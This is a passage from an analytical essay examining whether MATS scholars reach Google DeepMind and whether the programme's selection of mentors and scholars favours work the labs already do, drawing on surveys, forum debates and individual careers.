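The best support for the independence claim is how MATS is set up. A committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates prospective mentors, and MATS then adds some "diversity picks" because it suspects the committee of bias. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that several scholars had joined an interpretability stream with their own theory and seen it put into practice. In the comments on *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS said it keeps scholar support separate from evaluation, so that scholars can raise problems with support staff that they wouldn't take to a mentor. It also said it trains scholars to identify the ways AI could cause harm and work back from those to a research question.

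In a job advert for the lab, Farquhar and Shah say that any team member can raise an objection and colleagues will listen. Employers tend to describe themselves favourably in adverts, so this is weak evidence that it happens.

MATS's variety of views doesn't necessarily reach Google DeepMind. The programme could cover every serious view of alignment while the lab hired only from the few streams closest to its own work. Kidd's examples of scholars who became connectors, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Paul Riechers of Simplex and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, are good evidence that people with original ideas can come through MATS. But all three are at smaller research organisations, so their careers are little evidence of whether such people go to a frontier lab or would thrive in one.

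Asked which external research had been most useful to the lab, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control. His team had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's work gave it a distinction between models that developers can trust and models they can't, and a way to compare how safe and how useful different precautions are. He also said an outside paper on forecasting benchmark results had influenced a method for measuring AI progress that his team later developed with the research group Epoch. In both cases the lab could use published ideas without hiring anyone. The case for hiring people for their independence therefore depends on showing that a critic achieves more from inside, perhaps by seeing unpublished results or by pressing a point over many months.

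Mentoring could make an outsider's criticism more effective even if it doesn't lead to a job at the lab. Shah advises researchers who want a company to use their work to talk to someone there before they start, and he says that surprisingly few do. He also advises them to offer a solution or a way of measuring the problem, and to try the simplest method properly before a more complex one. A scholar with a mentor at the lab gets this sort of advice every week, so they are more likely to put a good objection in a form the lab can act on. The same advice could persuade a scholar to drop an objection early because nobody at the lab seems interested in it.

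## The case that the route selects for work labs already do

A scholar who drops an objection because nobody at the lab seems interested has at least had the objection. Sceptics of the route from MATS into labs think that most people with serious objections never get that far. This could happen without anyone trying to keep critics out. The sceptics' argument has four steps:

1. Mentors choose their own scholars.
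2. Mentors who work at labs prefer topics they know.
3. People who want lab jobs choose those topics.
4. Labs hire from the scholars who result.

A mild preference at each step could have a large effect overall. Suppose half of all applicants accept a lab's agenda, and they are 30% more likely than the other half to get through each step. After four steps, they would outnumber the others by almost three to one. These numbers are invented, and the real steps overlap. For example, if a mentor only takes people who want to study interpretability, there is nobody else left to filter out at later steps.

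The argument also assumes that people who work on a lab's topics tend to agree with the lab about them, which isn't always so.

### Mentors choose the scholars

There is good evidence for this step. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS picks mentors first and then admits scholars to their specifications, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Of the 429 people who applied for that cohort, 15% got in, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Some of the entry questions required specialist knowledge of the mentor's subject. David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model of a system that changes both smoothly and in jumps, with some randomness.

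Dalrymple's question shows a mentor selecting for his own agenda, which was provable safety, but it doesn't show selection for a lab's agenda. Explaining why scholars would end up resembling lab researchers in particular requires looking at how MATS chooses its mentors.

When choosing mentors in 2024, MATS considered how much an agenda could reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might lead to a new paradigm. Because a cohort of about 60 scholars was large relative to a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, MATS also worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field. It saw less value in mentors who already had a good supply of recruits, which should have counted against mentors at rich labs with their own recruiters.

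Funding may have had the opposite effect. The number of scholars MATS could take depended on its funding, which depended partly on how much funders liked that cohort's mentors. One reader of the retrospective argued that funders had strongly favoured research that can happen at labs, so the people MATS drew on were heavily skewed towards those who would work at one. If so, the selection starts before any mentor reads an application, and MATS could undo it only by finding funders with different preferences or accepting less money.

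MATS's caution about admissions probably makes this worse. The programme wrote that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant" because mentors' time is scarce. That is hard to reconcile with its belief that most of its impact came from a small number of exceptional people. Rejecting one of them by mistake would be a serious loss, whereas a weak scholar wastes a few hours of a mentor's week for a few months. A cautious mentor will want someone whose ability is easy to verify, and mentors can most easily verify ability in work like their own.

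### Lab mentors and familiar topics

Mentors have a practical reason to prefer scholars who will help with their existing research. In a survey of the winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said an extra scholar would have taken time away from their own projects. Mentors most commonly "shaped" their scholars' research, and some assigned a topic or offered a list. But the survey covered all mentors, so it can't show that lab mentors were more attached to their own topics than mentors at universities or non-profits.

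Lab mentors could still have a large effect by taking many scholars. MATS gave experienced mentors more places. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took ten of the cohort's 63 scholars after his research sprint, all to study mechanistic interpretability.

The online phase that Nanda ran beforehand included a discussion group on whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. That was a small part of five weeks, but it shows that a mentor can choose people for a narrow topic and still expect them to question its value. Shah's policy of sending some work outside the lab also slightly weakens this step of the argument.

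### Whether the topic or the wish for a lab job came first

The 2024 exchange between Akash, Ryan Kidd and Nanda, in the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, began with the survey in which Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top. The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 23 scholars answered and MATS had asked which organisations they would most like to see at a career fair. Kidd pointed out that the survey revealed little about how many scholars wanted to start something of their own.

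Kidd thought the scholars' research explained much of the result. About 28 of the 63 scholars (44%) worked on interpretability, where labs had some of the world's leading teams. About five (8%) worked on agent foundations, the mathematics and philosophy of what agents are and how they reason, and about two (3%) on formal verification, which means trying to prove that a system meets its specification. Kidd said scholars seemed to like the idea of working at a government institute or an evaluations organisation but preferred to continue their current research. He also saw a growing belief that most useful alignment research would happen at labs, or at outside auditors with special access to their models. Alumni who tried to found organisations were struggling to raise money.

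Akash replied that people probably want to work at labs because the research there interests them, but also take up that research because they want to work at labs. He didn't accept that scholars' interests were outside MATS's control, since MATS selects both the mentors and the scholars. Another fellowship, ERA, had decided that two-thirds of its fellows would work on governance or technical governance, so a programme could choose a different mix. He wondered whether the best use of MATS was really to be "an upskilling program for the scaling labs".

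Akash said that working in AI policy might bias him. He thought labs were popular enough, and paid well enough, to attract good technical people, whereas governments found it much harder. He wasn't claiming that safety teams at labs do harm. Much of Kidd's defence was that sending scholars to labs does some good. Akash complained that this didn't answer his question, which was whether it does more good than the alternatives.

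Kidd replied that MATS had tried to find governance mentors and mostly failed. In winter 2022–23 it supported two, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither wanted to keep scholars beyond the training phase. For summer 2023 it approached seven people, some of whom Akash had recommended, and only one was interested. Another attempt that winter had little success. MATS then contacted 25 researchers for the next two cohorts, and seven more expressed interest. It had four governance mentors for summer 2024. Kidd thought that other fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that some policy researchers might not want to be associated with a programme that had "alignment" in its name and close ties to Berkeley's rationalist community.

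This is a good explanation for the lack of governance research, but it doesn't explain the mix within technical research. MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability, the subject of 37% of scholars' talks, had been over-represented, and it planned to have less of it and more evaluations, oversight and control. Akash was right that MATS had considerable influence over what its scholars worked on, since it could plan this change. But labs also work on those areas, so a cohort with the new mix could be just as well suited to lab jobs as the old one. It would still have very few people in agent foundations.

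There is much less evidence that scholars choose topics in order to get lab jobs. Kidd accepted that money and status probably motivated some of them to some extent. He guessed that labs were so attractive partly because they offered better pay and working conditions than government, and partly because people felt that work on evaluations or policy leaves the real problem to somebody else. Scholars could have had either motive before they picked a research topic. At the end of the programme, one scholar named the labs' CV screen as an obstacle to a career, and another wanted to find out what the big labs' interviews test for. They may have wanted a lab job all along, or they may have come to want one during ten weeks among people who did. MATS could find out by asking applicants about their career plans before they choose a stream, then comparing the answers with their choices.

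### The dispute over scholars' commitment

Someone who cares more about the job than about the danger from AI will probably fit their research to the job. Kidd's main evidence that few scholars were like this was that mentors rated the scholars' commitment to reducing AI risk. The reader who pointed out that many of these mentors worked at labs wasn't reassured by their approval, because the mentors had made the career choice that worried the reader.

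Kidd responded that 63% of the scholars rated 5/10 or lower had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those rated 6/10 or higher. On average, lab mentors gave 78% of their scholars at least a 6, and the figure for mentors elsewhere was 90%.

Kidd thought the difference probably reflected both stricter lab mentors and less committed scholars, but the reader thought the scholars' lower commitment was a much more likely explanation. The reader also guessed that a comparison controlling for commitment would show a mild to moderate negative correlation, apparently meaning that lab mentors were less discerning than other mentors.

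If lab mentors simply rate more strictly, we can't learn anything from the figures about who ends up in their streams. If their scholars really are less committed, either lab streams attract more careerists or lab mentors care less about commitment when choosing scholars. If lab streams do attract more careerists, that would support the sceptics' claim that people pick topics to get a job. To tell these possibilities apart, MATS would need the same people to rate both groups of scholars.

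The percentages also describe very few people. Mentors evaluated 56 scholars that winter. If the commitment ratings cover the same 56, about eight scholars scored 5 or lower, and five of those eight (63%) had lab mentors. Lab mentors would have had about 18 of the 56 scholars overall, so at least five of the eight would have had lab mentors about 6% of the time by chance alone. A single strict mentor with several scholars could also account for most of the difference, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

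Kidd also thought the reader was suggesting that safety researchers at labs don't care whether their work does good, which he called manifestly false. The reader was instead worried that lab researchers are badly placed to judge whether working at a lab is harmful, because their jobs depend on believing that it isn't. Ratings of commitment can't rule this out, because a completely sincere mentor might choose equally sincere scholars and pass on the same blind spot.

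### Coding skill and conceptual understanding

Simon Lermen, who took part in MATS's fourth and eighth cohorts, started a discussion in 2025 about whether the programme was recruiting the right people. Scholars had improved on measures such as mentors' feedback and coding scores, but Lermen guessed that quality had fallen slightly between his two cohorts. The fourth cohort had more very weak scholars but also more who greatly impressed him.

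Lermen quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that half the people at the end of a MATS programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Lermen thought this was somewhat true. He had met scholars in the eighth cohort who seemed never to have considered the question, but he believed most were very concerned about the risk. He proposed testing applicants, without internet access or a language model, on questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power.

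One commenter blamed a change in the mentors. The latest cohort had five mentors listed under agency, but by the commenter's count only two worked on what agency is and how it works. Two others studied AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks, and one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. An early cohort, probably the third, had six mentors working roughly on the theory of agency, though it had fewer mentors overall. The commenter suspected that the field was drifting towards topics that are easy to study with machine learning methods, and that a larger share of mentors might now work at labs, but gave no figures for that share.

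The fall from six to two fits the sceptics' account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which experiments became more informative as models improved and researchers everywhere shifted towards experimental work. A drop in theory at MATS would be good evidence of the labs' influence only if theory had declined less in places with fewer ties to labs.

Another commenter thought the change was right. They argued that the field early on needed people who could weigh up the main alignment strategies, but that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, and the experiments need complicated training setups, so the bottleneck is execution. They concluded that MATS should leave the choice of scholars almost entirely to mentors, and that a person could build useful tools for alignment research without believing in existential risk.

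Other participants raised several objections. Senior researchers have had more ideas than time for years, so that can't explain why MATS should want different people now. Someone who understands the field well could work on something other than the mentors' ideas, which matters if those ideas all rest on similar beliefs. Another participant doubted that the ideas were good, since nobody seems to have one that is likely to solve alignment. And people who join MATS without being motivated by the risk will tend to choose work for its pay and prestige after they leave, when MATS can no longer influence them.

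Most of the people who report a shortage of execution have ideas waiting for someone to carry them out. Shah has described his own team's needs in much the same way. These reports are good evidence that they could use more help, but poor evidence that their ideas are right. If the ideas are wrong, choosing strong engineers to carry them out produces a lot of competent work on the wrong problem, by people who weren't chosen for their ability to notice the mistake. The commenter who had defended leaving the choice to mentors later partly agreed with the critics, accepting that mentors are likely to be short-sighted and to optimise for finishing the current project. MATS might need to counterbalance this by looking for people who would reduce risk over a whole career.

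A different commenter suggested that both sides could be right about quality. Early scholars, whom MATS chose more for their interest in a then obscure field, may have been weaker on average but more varied. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose early scholars averaged 0 on some scale of ability with a standard deviation of 1.3, and later scholars average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. About 1% of the early group would score above 3, compared with about 0.35% of the later one. If a few exceptional people do most of the good, as MATS believes, the early cohorts could have achieved more, so the rise in average ratings and coding scores since then can't settle the matter. The commenter called the idea about 80% armchair reasoning.

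One participant in the discussion also gave some evidence in MATS's favour. They recalled having similar criticisms of the winter 2023–24 cohort, when they estimated that a third to a half of all projects were in mechanistic interpretability. Many strong engineers were deferring to a few senior researchers about whether the work was useful. The participant thought the field would be meaningfully worse off today if this had continued, but MATS moved away from it afterwards. They weren't sure how that happened, but the planned cut described in the retrospective is at least part of the explanation.

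MATS announced that plan in May 2024, when Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were still concentrating on sparse autoencoders. The programme therefore wasn't just following that team's priorities when it decided that one of the labs' favourite subjects was taking up too much of its portfolio. This counts against the idea that MATS simply supplies whatever labs want.

### Deference to mentors

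The programme itself could also lead scholars to agree with a lab. In 2023, some people in the field worried that training programmes were producing researchers who deferred to their mentors and never examined the assumptions behind their work. Kidd called the concern real and important. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, he said MATS encouraged scholars to own their projects and told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without taking that view as settled.

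MATS also arranged for scholars to meet people who disagreed with their mentors. Scholars spent far more time with their peers than with their mentors. Those in the same stream generally shared an office, but MATS tried to split them up for housing and discussion groups. Seminar speakers held opposing views. Several scholars had switched mentors when their interests diverged. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a plan describing a threat from AI and explaining how their project would help.

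A reader replied that too little deference could be just as harmful. Beginners who learn mainly from other beginners repeat basic mistakes, the reader argued, and if the field is making any progress, newcomers should expect to learn from people who know more. Kidd agreed that both were dangers. MATS selected scholars partly for their ability to absorb their mentors' views, because the field would fill with naive, overconfident opinions if nobody learned from experts. It then gave scholars ways to examine their assumptions and argue with peers, so that deference wouldn't leave the field stuck in its existing paradigms.

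That is a sensible design, but it selects for the ability to absorb a mentor's views more strongly than it encourages scholars to question them. The selection happens before the programme, when most applicants are rejected, while the encouragement comes later and is easier to ignore. In winter 2023–24, MATS held seven weekly discussions on strategy, including one on how to prioritise safety research and another on what AI labs were doing. The median scholar went to four, and more than half of scholars would have preferred fewer discussions. MATS decided to make them opt-in for the next cohort. Scholars with deadlines had understandable reasons to stay away, but those who most needed to question their mentor's agenda may have been the least likely to attend.

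The research plan required more thought, since 60 of its 100 marks were for the threat and the explanation of how the project would help. By winter 2023–24, though, scholars submitted it halfway through the research phase, when most would already have been working on a project for weeks. MATS also designed it to resemble an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable funder of alignment research. A scholar could get high marks for arguing persuasively for the mentor's project without considering whether another would be better.

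Scholars' ratings of their own progress suggest that they learned somewhat more about existing research agendas than about forming their own. Their average gain was 1.93 points out of ten for understanding the main alignment organisations' agendas, compared with 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for understanding how AI risk arises and how their work might reduce it. A perfect score on the first measure meant being able to present any of the agendas as fluently as one of the organisation's own researchers. This is only weak evidence, because the differences are small and people are poor judges of their own taste.

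Scholars also had reason to keep their mentors happy, because admission to the 2024 extension depended partly on the mentor's endorsement, along with the marks for the research plan and whether the scholar had found outside funding. Most applicants got in, so an ordinary disagreement probably wouldn't have kept anyone out. One critic argued that the series of applications and grant proposals pushes newcomers towards research that is easy to start, both during the programme and afterwards. Kidd disagreed with the critic about the value of MATS, but he accepted that people so new to research shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications. He wanted to find money that would let some scholars explore for a year or two without conditions.

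### What Google DeepMind hires for

Mentors judged that 23 of the 56 scholars they evaluated in winter 2023–24 could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one, compared with nine who could found a research organisation. However, they were judging scholars' prospects at labs in general, and labs don't all want the same kind of researcher.

In their July 2026 hiring post, Farquhar and Shah name four ways they believe their team differs from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. The team builds technical tools that governance will need, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and prefers producing knowledge to advocacy. It also concentrates on AI systems much more capable than today's and tries to make all its projects serve one overall approach. A scholar could spend a year on exactly the work Anthropic wants and still be a poor match for this team. The sceptics'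 argument is therefore weaker when it treats the labs' work as a single agenda.

This team, though, deliberately selects for fit. Farquhar and Shah say in the post that their main reason for writing down these differences is "to select for candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about this approach", because such people will probably fit in better. They also say it would be bad if everyone in the field gave up advocacy in exchange for knowledge.

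How much criticism this filters out depends on what is being criticised. The description wouldn't put off someone who likes all four features of the team's approach but thinks that debate will never work, or that the team relies too much on reading models' chains of thought. It would be more likely to deter someone who thinks a safety team should be warning the public. For example, the team studied when it is risky to train a model on its chain of thought, when it could have built demonstrations of such training going wrong. A researcher who believes the world needs vivid demonstrations would think the team had misunderstood its purpose, and would have good reason to apply elsewhere.

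Farquhar and Shah write that the team gets a lot done because its members are "on the same page", and soon afterwards that there is "significant disagreement within the team on the details and the best plan". Both can be true if members agree about the danger and the general approach but argue about what to do next. That disagreement could include critical ideas, but the post gives no example of one, or of a plan that changed because somebody objected. People who disagree more deeply may read the description and decide not to apply, in which case even the lab's own records of whom it rejected won't include them.

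## How many scholars reached Google DeepMind, and by what paths

Neither MATS nor Google DeepMind appears to have published how many MATS scholars the lab has hired. Public evidence shows that the lab hired two, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, and probably a third, Callum McDougall. All three did interpretability research with Neel Nanda. There are probably others, since engineers who work on Gemini's safety features are much harder to trace than researchers who publish papers.

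The size of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team limits how many scholars could have joined it. If it had 30 to 50 people in 2024, the growth its leaders reported that year means it had added only about 14 to 24 since the start of 2023, not counting replacements for people who left. MATS had 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort alone. Even if MATS had supplied half of the team's growth, a remarkable share, that would be 7 to 12 people. The limit is higher now because the team has had two more years to hire, though it has been hiring less than its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI.

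### What MATS publishes about its alumni

MATS says that Google DeepMind has hired its alumni but doesn't say how many. A version of the MATS home page from earlier in 2026 lists the lab second among more than twenty employers. The same page profiles 13 former scholars, of whom three work at Anthropic, one at the UK AI Security Institute, and none at Google DeepMind. MATS chooses whom to profile, so the profiles are weak evidence of how many alumni work at the lab.

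The figure MATS advertises most is that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. In its January 2026 call for applicants, MATS gave this figure for alumni in general and added that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another announcement for the same cohort, MATS gave the same percentages only for people who had finished before 2025. The narrower version is easier to believe, because many scholars who started in 2025 would still have been on an extension or looking for work. Neither version shows how many alumni joined Google DeepMind, because the 80% also includes researchers elsewhere, such as those living on grants.

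A 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes has the same problem. It received 72 replies, from 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over half had got past the first round of interviews for a job since MATS, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

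One reader asked whether the 49% included safety roles at labs, and requested a separate figure for them. MATS replied that scholars on labs' safety teams had generally put themselves in that category. It added that it was finding out where every alumnus had ended up, which was usually public information, and would share the results separately. It doesn't appear to have done so yet. A list of employers by cohort would replace most of the guesswork that follows, and judging by its reply, MATS could produce one without much difficulty.

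### Seven of Nanda's fifty scholars

The best published figure covers only Nanda's stream. In August 2025 he wrote that seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier labs. He had about 50 alumni, according to a version of his MATS mentor page, so the seven were about 14% of them. He named only Conmy, who then led the applied interpretability team, as working at Google DeepMind, and didn't say how the other six were divided among labs.

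The 14% figure may understate how many of Nanda's scholars get jobs at labs. He counted only people doing interpretability at the time, which leaves out anyone who had left a lab or was doing other safety work there. His 50 alumni may also include the eight scholars of summer 2025, who had had little time to apply for jobs. Without them, the share would be about 17%.

However, Nanda's stream is a poor guide to the rest of MATS. He runs a team at a frontier lab, teaches a subject that labs hire for, and picks his scholars after watching them do research for two weeks. A stream in agent foundations, for example, might have sent nobody to labs. There is therefore no good reason to apply his stream's 14% rate to all 446 people MATS had counted by January 2026, which would mean about 62 had gone to labs.

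Nanda's scholars also reached senior jobs elsewhere. In the same post he said that two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute.

### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The published analysis of them belongs to the same unsigned set as the studies of summer 2026 admissions. It recommends what to do for the next cohort, so it is almost certainly MATS's own work. It covers the 106 respondents from summer 2023 onwards for whom there was application data, grouped by the latest stage they had attended. MATS reported these destinations:

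| Latest stage attended | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| Extension after winter 2023–24 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Summer 2024 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| Extension after summer 2024 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Extension after winter 2024–25 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
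| Summer 2025 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| Extension after summer 2025 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

Taken literally, the last column means that about 86 of the 106 respondents (81%) worked at a frontier lab. The column can't be a count of jobs. About 101 of the same people supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation, so at least 81 would have to be in both categories. All 18 people in the newest extension would also have been at frontier labs, when they had probably only just begun the extension. The table also conflicts with the analysis's written summary, which puts the share working at AI safety non-profits or companies at 50–80% or more across cohorts.

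MATS doesn't define the frontier lab column. The column may include looser connections to a lab than a job, or someone may have miscoded the answers. In either case, it isn't a reliable way to estimate how many scholars labs have hired, and it doesn't separate Google DeepMind from the other labs.

The survey would probably be too favourable even with a clear definition, because alumni chose whether to answer, and MATS acknowledges that those who did were disproportionately engaged and successful. The survey is more useful for learning how people get jobs. When asked how MATS had helped them, 21 respondents mentioned a reference from their mentor and 30 mentioned a stronger CV. These answers suggest that some employers consider mentors' references, though not necessarily Google DeepMind.

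### What happened after the 2024 extension

Alumni who do well are more likely to answer surveys and appear on home pages. A follow-up of the MATS extension had less favourable results. Thirty-six scholars took part in the extension, which ran from April to July 2024, after the winter 2023–24 programme. About five months after it ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job.

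Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were studying for PhDs. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research, and another was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. In its summary, MATS put 6% (one person) at technical safety organisations, but it later said about 17% had found work at established organisations. The higher figure may include jobs outside safety.

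According to MATS, most of the scholars had aimed to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of anyone who planned to do this succeeding. Several had tried and failed, and at least one scholar who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. One scholar did join a frontier lab, in a technical role unrelated to safety. Scholars who planned to do a PhD did better, and two got their first choice. Another scholar got a job at a safety organisation as planned, and thought this probably wouldn't have happened without MATS.

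It isn't clear how many scholars wanted to work at a lab. Information about their plans comes from an earlier survey with 16 replies, mostly from people working at the London office. About 43% of respondents put joining an existing safety organisation first, and about 56% put it second. That category covered non-profits as well as labs, and included general engineering and capabilities jobs. MATS could check whether a plan had worked out only for people who answered both surveys, so it could have compared plans with results for at most 16 people, and fewer still would have been aiming for a lab.

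With numbers this small, having no successes can easily be bad luck. If ten of the scholars wanted a lab job and each had a 20% chance of getting one, there would still be about an 11% probability that all ten failed. The result makes it unlikely that lab jobs were easy to get, but it is consistent with a chance of either one in ten or one in fifty.

Five months is also a short time to get hired by a lab. Google DeepMind's hiring process takes at least a couple of months, and the team doesn't always have open positions. Some scholars in the survey were unsure whether to wait for a particular opening at a frontier lab. Half the cohort didn't answer the follow-up. People who had just started demanding jobs may have been less likely to answer, but people who were disappointed with how things had gone may have been too.

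The scholars' own worries help explain the result. At least 60% were concerned about their technical readiness, and they mentioned that top labs asked for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering experience, which a few months of research can't provide. Publishing didn't guarantee a job either, since 75% of the extension scholars had released their results in some form. MATS described unemployment among its alumni as a partial failure of how it prepared people to leave, and planned to offer more career coaching and help with backup plans.

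### The mentors' more hopeful forecast

Mentors had been much more optimistic about the winter 2023–24 cohort, from which the extension drew its scholars. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that mentors thought 41% of the scholars they evaluated could get an offer from a lab's safety team. Those in the extension probably had at least average prospects, since a mentor's endorsement helped scholars get in. At that rate, about seven of the 18 scholars in the follow-up would have received such offers.

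The two results can be reconciled. Mentors were judging who could get an offer within a year if they wanted one, and MATS contacted the scholars about nine months after the main programme ended. Some of the 18 wanted to do something else. The follow-up also leaves out the 27 or so of the cohort's 63 scholars who didn't do the extension. They may include some of the strongest candidates, because a scholar who got a lab job in the spring of 2024 would have had little reason to spend four more months at MATS.

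But part of the gap is probably real. A mentor can tell whether someone is good enough for a safety team without knowing how many posts there will be or who else will apply. If labs had 10 vacancies and 50 capable applicants, they would reject 40 even if mentors had judged every scholar's ability correctly. Mentors may also be generous when asked whether a scholar they like *could* get an offer. The 41% is therefore a better estimate of how many scholars were near the labs' standard than of how many would be hired.

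Capable people may also not be hired because safety teams are short of managers. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had as many as 18 people reporting to them, which helps explain why labs want recruits who can soon lead others. A scholar who does good research under close supervision may not be ready to do that, even with a published paper.

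### From Redwood Research to Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Conmy's path into the lab is the easiest to trace. According to his website, he studied mathematics at Cambridge from 2019 to 2022 and interned as a software engineer at Meta for part of 2021. He then worked as a researcher at Redwood Research until 2023. Before he came to MATS, he co-wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*, which examined how a small language model predicts which name should come next in a sentence.

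In July 2023 Conmy received $52,000 to spend six months working with Nanda. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose grantmakers made the award through the Long-Term Future Fund, says they were particularly impressed by his earlier research and cites that paper as an example. They also noted that Nanda had successfully mentored other junior researchers. Conmy's CV describes this period as "SERI MATS & Independent Research". He joined Google DeepMind before the end of the year, so he was hired during the six months or very soon afterwards.

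So he was an independent researcher for only part of one year, between two jobs. He already had experience at a safety organisation and a well-regarded paper, and grantmakers had judged his work before the lab did. His career is good evidence that the route can take someone into Google DeepMind quickly, but much weaker evidence that it brings in people who have spent years working alone or who are unknown in the field.

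On his website, Conmy still listed Google DeepMind as his employer in June 2026 and said he worked on the later stages of training Gemini, to align it better. MATS now lists him at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind among his previous employers. Unless one of the pages is wrong, he probably left Google DeepMind in mid-2026, after about two and a half years.

Because he has left, Conmy belongs in a total of everyone the lab has ever hired from MATS, but not in a count of its current staff. Nanda's figure of seven also counted current staff. If that count were repeated now, Conmy's move from one frontier lab to another wouldn't change it, provided he still does interpretability, but the number at Google DeepMind would fall by one.

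A mentor at Anthropic still takes on people from Nanda's research sprint, so a newcomer could enter MATS through a selection process run by a Google DeepMind researcher and be mentored at Anthropic.

### Engels, McDougall and the limits of tracing people through papers

Like Conmy, Engels was already an experienced interpretability researcher when he joined Nanda's stream. Nanda has named both as examples of scholars who arrived with several very good papers. By 2025 Engels was writing with the lab's interpretability team about its general approach, and in 2026 he was second author of a paper on building monitoring tools for Gemini, according to the publications on Conmy's website. He has also supervised projects in Nanda's stream.

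Nanda takes many beginners, but the two hires whose backgrounds are clearest were not beginners. That might be a coincidence, or people with a publication record might be easier to trace, but it fits Kidd's comment to The Cognitive Revolution that people who come to MATS with research experience do much better on average than those with less.

McDougall's connection with MATS is less certain. He, Conmy and Cody Rushing were joint first authors of *Copy Suppression*, a study of one kind of component in a language model, and Nanda was last author. Conmy had told the grantmakers he was investigating a similar question, so this was probably the work they funded. McDougall later appeared on the Google DeepMind team's reports, and in 2025 he was first author of the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, the lab's set of interpretability tools. It is reasonable to count him as a probable hire from the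 programme, but his papers don't show whether he was a student, employed or independent beforehand.

The paper's third lead author, Rushing, also worked closely with Nanda on it but went elsewhere. When he described himself for the MATS home page, he was an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin and was working on AI control with Redwood Research.

Current evidence doesn't justify including Bilal Chughtai in the count. His name appears on several of the interpretability team's papers from 2025 and 2026, which is a good sign that he works there but doesn't show that he attended MATS.

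MATS scholars often publish with lab staff without joining the lab, so co-authorship alone doesn't show that a scholar was hired. Robert Krzyzanowski appears on at least six papers and research posts with Conmy, most of them also with Nanda, but MATS lists him at Poseidon Research and he calls himself an independent AI safety researcher. A count of the lab's hires based on the names on its papers would probably have included him. The evidence of employment is stronger for Engels and McDougall, because they have had leading roles in work on the lab's own models and tools.

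### Scholars who went elsewhere

Joseph Bloom was in Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24, the cohort that led into the discouraging 2024 extension, and wrote a 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders with Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda. According to MATS, he is now head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, and he is probably one of the two team leaders Nanda had in mind. A count of lab hires would leave him out, although his team works on much the same problems.

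The careers of the three Anthropic employees profiled by MATS suggest that the choice of mentor affects which lab a scholar joins. Nina Panickssery worked with Evan Hubinger in summer 2023, published a prize-winning paper on steering a model's behaviour, and became a research scientist at Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. Hubinger had mentored Johannes Treutlein a year earlier, before moving to Anthropic. Treutlein started a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and joined Anthropic in 2024. Dan Valentine's mentor was Ethan Perez, another Anthropic researcher. Similarly, Conmy and Engels were mentored by Nanda and joined him at Google DeepMind.

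Five people are too few to establish a rule, especially when MATS selected three of them for its home page. The pattern also has at least two possible explanations. A mentor may recommend a scholar to colleagues, or the scholar may have chosen both the mentor and the lab because of an interest in the same research. Under either explanation, someone who wants to work at Google DeepMind has reason to apply to a mentor there, but the mentor affects the hiring decision only under the first.

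Treutlein's career also shows that a cohort can be judged too soon. He took about two years to get from MATS to a frontier lab, so a survey five months after the programme would have recorded him as a PhD student. Four scholars from the 2024 extension were recorded that way at five months, and some of them may have joined labs since.

Anthropic's faster growth could explain why it is more prominent than Google DeepMind among these examples. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. Google DeepMind's team had grown by 37% when its leaders reported on it in 2024. A team of 40 would have 80 new places to fill at the first rate and about 15 at the second, so the two labs could hire very different numbers of MATS scholars even if they valued the programme equally.

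Jay Bailey, another alumnus profiled by MATS, has had a less direct career. After the programme he went home to Australia with funding for a project with someone he had met at MATS, and said he was getting significantly further in organisations' hiring processes than before. He later evaluated frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute, but has since left. His profile lists him at the non-profit Arcadia Impact and describes him as looking to contribute to technical AI safety.

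## Whether scholars brought criticism into the lab's research

A lab can hire a scholar without adopting any of the scholar's objections. Before anyone can say that a critical idea reached Google DeepMind through MATS, three things need to be true:

1. A scholar held the idea before joining the lab.
2. The scholar argued for it after joining.
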